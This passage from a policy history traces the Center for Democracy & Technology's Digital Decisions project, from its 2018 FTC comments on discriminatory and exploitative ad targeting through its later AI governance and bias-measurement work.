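Two years later, CDT had a law and an agency in mind. Natasha Duarte signed its August 20, 2018, comments to the FTC, which include a sentence on the aims of Digital Decisions. This is the best evidence that she worked on the project.

CDT was concerned about advertisers that keep minority groups from seeing ads for homes and jobs, and about others that seek out vulnerable people and offer them bad deals.

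Its main example of exclusion was Facebook's "ethnic affinity" categories. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica placed housing ads that excluded users in the African American, Hispanic and Asian American categories. Facebook planned to enforce its ban on such targeting with machine learning, but when ProPublica tried again in 2017, it could still exclude people by ethnic affinity, as well as by categories such as "Judaism", "moms" and "wheelchair ramp".

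In July 2018, Facebook settled with Washington State and agreed to remove more categories, but only those that directly describe a protected trait. It could no longer let these advertisers exclude "Chinese people", but it did not have to stop them from excluding people interested in "Chinese literature". CDT concluded that regulators had to look at discriminatory results as well as the categories on offer.

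Google's ads also differed by gender. In a 2015 experiment, Amit Datta and two colleagues created 1,000 simulated users with identical browsing behavior, half set to male and half to female in Google's ad settings. Google showed a career coaching service's ads for "$200k+" executive jobs 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group.

The profiles differed only in gender, so the gender setting probably caused the gap, but the experiment could not show how. The advertiser might have asked for men, or Google's software might have predicted that men were more likely to click. The distinction matters for enforcement because the first explanation points to the advertiser and the second to Google.

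CDT's evidence on Facebook's "lookalike audiences" shows how exclusion can happen without anyone choosing it. An advertiser uploads a list of people, such as its customers, and Facebook finds other users who resemble them. In 2018, Till Speicher and colleagues found that the new audience reproduced biases in the original list. If African Americans were underrepresented on the list, they were likely to be underrepresented among those who saw the ad.

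Suppose the company with the hiring model uploads a list of its current employees to Facebook, and few of them live in the countryside. Facebook may then show the job ad mostly to people in cities. A rural worker who never sees the ad won't apply, so she is not among the 100 rural applicants whose pass rate the company could check, and an audit of the hiring software alone would miss her.

Removing sensitive categories would not solve this either. Speicher and colleagues found that 89 percent of the Facebook audience for "BlackNews.com" had the African American affinity label, compared with 16 percent of the reference population. An advertiser could therefore use an interest in the site as a proxy.

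As an example of exploitative targeting, CDT described how companies find customers for payday loans, which are small, expensive, short-term loans. These companies can show ads to people who search for phrases like "need money to pay rent", collect their personal details and sell those details to lenders. Data brokers, which trade in personal information, also sort people into groups. One group, "Rural Everlasting", consisted of single people over 66 with little education or wealth.

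This part of the evidence is weaker. It shows that companies could find vulnerable people, but CDT did not measure how many accepted a harmful offer because of targeting. CDT wrote that the practices it described were "not necessarily unlawful".

### The unfairness argument

Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
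- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

CDT had a strong case on the second condition. People cannot avoid a harm they do not know about, and a woman who never saw the executive job ads could not have known that men did. Vulnerable people may also find it hard to resist an offer timed for a crisis, such as a payday loan ad shown to someone who has just lost a job.

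CDT said less about substantial injury and about whether the harm outweighed the benefits. A person who misses one job ad may not be harmed if she finds the job elsewhere, so the FTC would need some way to show substantial injury. CDT acknowledged that targeting can help consumers see relevant ads and help businesses find customers, but it did not try to show that the harm was greater than these benefits. Its argument therefore gave the FTC a reason to investigate but was not a complete case against any company.

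CDT wanted the FTC to use civil rights law as a guide. Section 5 lets the agency consider established public policies as evidence of unfairness, and several laws against discrimination in housing, credit and employment cover disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination. CDT did not mention that the next sentence of the statute bars the agency from using public policy as the primary basis for finding a practice unfair, so the FTC would still have to prove injury.

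The FTC's unfairness authority is useful because it does not depend on a list of protected traits. CDT asked the FTC to address discrimination based on characteristics that the civil rights statutes do not list, such as being LGBTQ, in poor health or short of money. The same reasoning could help rural applicants.

Speicher and colleagues had recommended judging ads by who sees them, because an advertiser's intent is hard to establish and a well-meaning advertiser can still cause harm. CDT agreed that results mattered but wanted the FTC to consider the targeting tools and methods too. In the Google experiment, for example, the advertiser's settings might show who caused the gap found by counting ads.

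CDT cited the FTC's 1997 complaint against the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds as precedent for action against exploitative ads. The FTC had accused the company of aiming cigarette advertising at minors, but it dismissed the complaint in 1999. The case shows that the agency had been willing to make this kind of argument, but not that the argument would succeed.

### Who would be responsible?

Federal housing rules prohibit advertisers from choosing media in a way that denies people information about homes because of their race. CDT wrote in a footnote that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act likely shielded Facebook itself from a claim under these rules, citing a 2008 decision in favor of the classified ads site Craigslist. Section 230 generally protects online services from liability for what their users publish. Lange and her colleague Emma Llansó had taken the same view of Facebook's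 liability in 2016.

Section 230 has no exception for the FTC Act, so Facebook could have tried the same defense against the FTC. In its proposal, CDT did not explain how the agency should overcome that defense, or who should be responsible if a lookalike audience was biased but neither Facebook nor the advertiser had intended it.

The footnote favored Facebook, one of CDT's largest donors, but the comments do not look like an attempt to protect a donor. CDT had defended online speech since the 1990s, and in the same comments it criticized Facebook's safeguards and asked for enforcement against a kind of advertising that Facebook sold.

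CDT's reading of Section 230 is less secure now. In *Vargas v. Facebook* (2023), a federal appeals court refused to dismiss a housing discrimination suit under Section 230 because the plaintiffs were challenging Facebook's own targeting tools. The decision is not binding precedent.

Facebook changed its practices mainly because of claims under civil rights law. In March 2019, it settled with the American Civil Liberties Union, the National Fair Housing Alliance and others, and agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code. The federal housing department charged Facebook with discrimination later that month. In a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department, Facebook's parent company, Meta, agreed to stop using the successor to lookalike audiences for such ads and to build a system to reduce disparities in who sees housing ads.

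### What CDT reused in 2019 and 2020

The clearest link between Digital Decisions and CDT's later work is CDT's June 2019 advice to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. *Developing a Federal AI Standards Engagement Plan* (2019) cites the Digital Decisions webpage for three of its concerns about AI: disparate impact, accountability and reliability. It also cites the Google experiment, the work of Speicher and colleagues, and ProPublica's reporting. Duarte was one of its five signatories.

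CDT also revised its position on reliability. Its earlier standard had referred to what designers expected, but it now described unreliable models as those that "fail to meet their stated goals". The drug company's quiz would probably fail the new standard, because its analysis of the answers was fake.

CDT had also become more favorable to transparency. In the Digital Decisions library, it had rejected publishing technical details as a solution to unfairness. In 2019, it told NIST that internal or independent evaluators must be able to examine a system's training data and source code. The two positions are compatible, since auditors can examine code that isn't published. But CDT also wrote that techniques for checking secret software should supplement transparency rather than replace it.

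Much of CDT's advice was about documentation. It recommended "datasheets", which describe a data set's origin, purpose and known biases, and "model cards", which do something similar for a trained model. A company that bought hiring software with a datasheet could see whether the training data included many rural employees.

CDT also raised a practical problem with testing for disparate impact. A company that does not know its applicants' race cannot directly compare pass rates by race. Lenders sometimes infer race from other information, but these guesses can be wrong. CDT also noted that few companies shared what they had learned about testing. It asked NIST to study inference methods, develop safeguards for the sensitive data and standardize test data that organizations could share.

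A mass email from August 2020 also contains text from the project, though it does not mention Digital Decisions. CDT (2020) opened the email with the library's first sentence, lightly edited and with "artificial intelligence" added, and reused the library's description of how CDT works with stakeholders.

By July 2020, CDT had moved from interpreting civil rights groups' standards to helping write them. It had not signed the 2014 principles, but that month it joined the Leadership Conference and other organizations in releasing principles on the use of AI in hiring. CDT's wording reflected this change. In 2018, it had said it was building on principles "established by the civil rights community", which became "established in conjunction with the civil rights community" in 2020.

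### The AI Governance Lab

CDT announced the AI Governance Lab on October 23, 2023, according to its newsletter *AI Regulation Heats Up* (2023). The Lab was to work directly with AI companies, support public interest advocates and advise policymakers on standards. Its funders included the Ford Foundation, Open Society Foundations and Siegel Family Endowment, according to Biometric Update's *New public policy group forms to address AI risks*.

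These aims are close to those of Digital Decisions, which also brought companies and advocates together to make principles practical. But CDT presented the Lab as new, and neither the newsletter nor the news report mentions the older project.

The one staff link is Hannah Quay-de la Vallee, a senior technologist whom CDT lists on the Lab's leadership team and who signed the 2019 comments with Duarte. Those comments drew on Digital Decisions, but signing them does not show that she worked on the project itself. Kevin Bankston, the Lab's senior adviser, previously ran CDT's free expression project, but that was about ten years before 2024.

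Bogen is a more important source of the Lab's ideas. As a policy analyst at Upturn, she worked with David Robinson on *Public Scrutiny of Automated Decisions* and helped write Upturn's comments for the FTC. She then went to Meta, where ITIF's short biography, *Miranda Bogen*, credits her with large-scale efforts to measure and reduce bias in AI products. In *How the leaders of CDT's new AI lab want to shape the policy conversation*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, she said that people tend to agree on high-level concepts, and that the details of implementation decide whether those concepts work.

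CDT had said much the same in 2018, but Bogen did not need to learn it from CDT. If anything, the documented influence went from Upturn to CDT. CDT relied on Upturn's research about Facebook and payday loans in its FTC comments, and in 2019 it cited a report on hiring algorithms by Bogen and her Upturn colleague Aaron Rieke.

CDT's later AI work also grew out of its work on schools. Its Student Privacy Project began in 2018, and by 2020 CDT was promoting a publication on fairness in schools' use of algorithms and student data. CDT's Equity in Civic Tech team now advises schools and public agencies on AI. Digital Decisions was aimed mainly at private companies, so it is unlikely to be the only source of this public-sector work.

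### Measuring bias without data on race

The Lab's first major report, *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, May 2024), addresses the testing problem that CDT had described to NIST. It sets out ways to find disparities when an organization lacks data on people's race, sex or other traits.

The most direct method is to ask people about their traits. An organization can also infer those traits, combine its records with another data set, or look for groups with bad outcomes without naming the groups in advance. Some methods need no data about real applicants. For example, a company could send its hiring software invented résumés that are identical except for names common in different communities, and compare the scores.

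The Digital Decisions library presented proxies mainly as a way for bias to enter a system, but Bogen showed that they can also help people detect that bias. A lender that does not know applicants' race could compare results in mostly Black and mostly white ZIP codes. If applicants from the mostly Black areas do worse, the lender has a reason to investigate, although the comparison does not show that Black applicants do worse than others within each area.

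Collecting more data risks surveillance, mislabeling and deliberate misuse, so Bogen recommended methods that avoid storing sensitive details alongside people's identities. For example, a separate team can hold the data, or an organization can add random noise to its statistics to make individuals harder to identify. She argued that organizations should test even when data is missing, without using testing to justify collecting everything.

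This is more useful to a company than the library's general demand for fair results, and close to what CDT had asked NIST to provide. But the resemblance does not prove that the 2019 comments led to the report. Bogen and colleagues had already surveyed, in 2020, how US discrimination law treats the collection of sensitive data, as *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020) notes.

In *Applying Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Governance in Practice*, published the same month, Bogen and Winecoff (2024) addressed a weakness of CDT's 2017 tool, which relied on engineers and product managers to notice problems themselves. They recommended putting social scientists on product teams early, involving the people a system affects, and being willing to cancel a launch. For hiring software, they wanted companies to track who gets good jobs over time as well as whom the software rejects.

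### After 2024

In January, Bogen (2025) shared an explainer on hypothesis testing that used simulations of a hypothetical hiring algorithm. A hypothesis test calculates how likely a gap at least as large as the one observed would be if the groups had the same chance of passing. If 60 of 100 urban applicants and 30 of 100 rural ones pass, luck would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 times. If the numbers are 6 of 10 and 3 of 10, luck is a plausible explanation. The test helps an auditor decide whether a gap is real, but not whether it is unfair.

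The Lab also worked with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, on a report about AI assurance, which CDT described as a field concerned with whether AI works as intended. This is similar to the old reliability standard, but CDT doesn't connect the two in its description.

Federal policy has since turned against disparate impact, an idea on which much of this work depends. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. A year earlier, Bogen had urged regulators to use more measurement methods in civil rights investigations.

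The order left the underlying laws in place. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law, and the Supreme Court recognized it in housing law in 2015, so private plaintiffs can still bring such claims. Companies can still run the tests, but they have less reason to fear a federal investigation if they ignore the results. An FTC that follows the order is also unlikely to bring the cases CDT wanted in 2018.

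State law has become more important as a result. In comments to California's privacy agency, CDT (2023) had already described the information rights in two federal credit laws as limited and indirect. CDT (2024) welcomed a Colorado law on automated decisions in high-stakes areas but thought its protections fell short. In 2025, CDT took part in debates over that law and opposed a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation.
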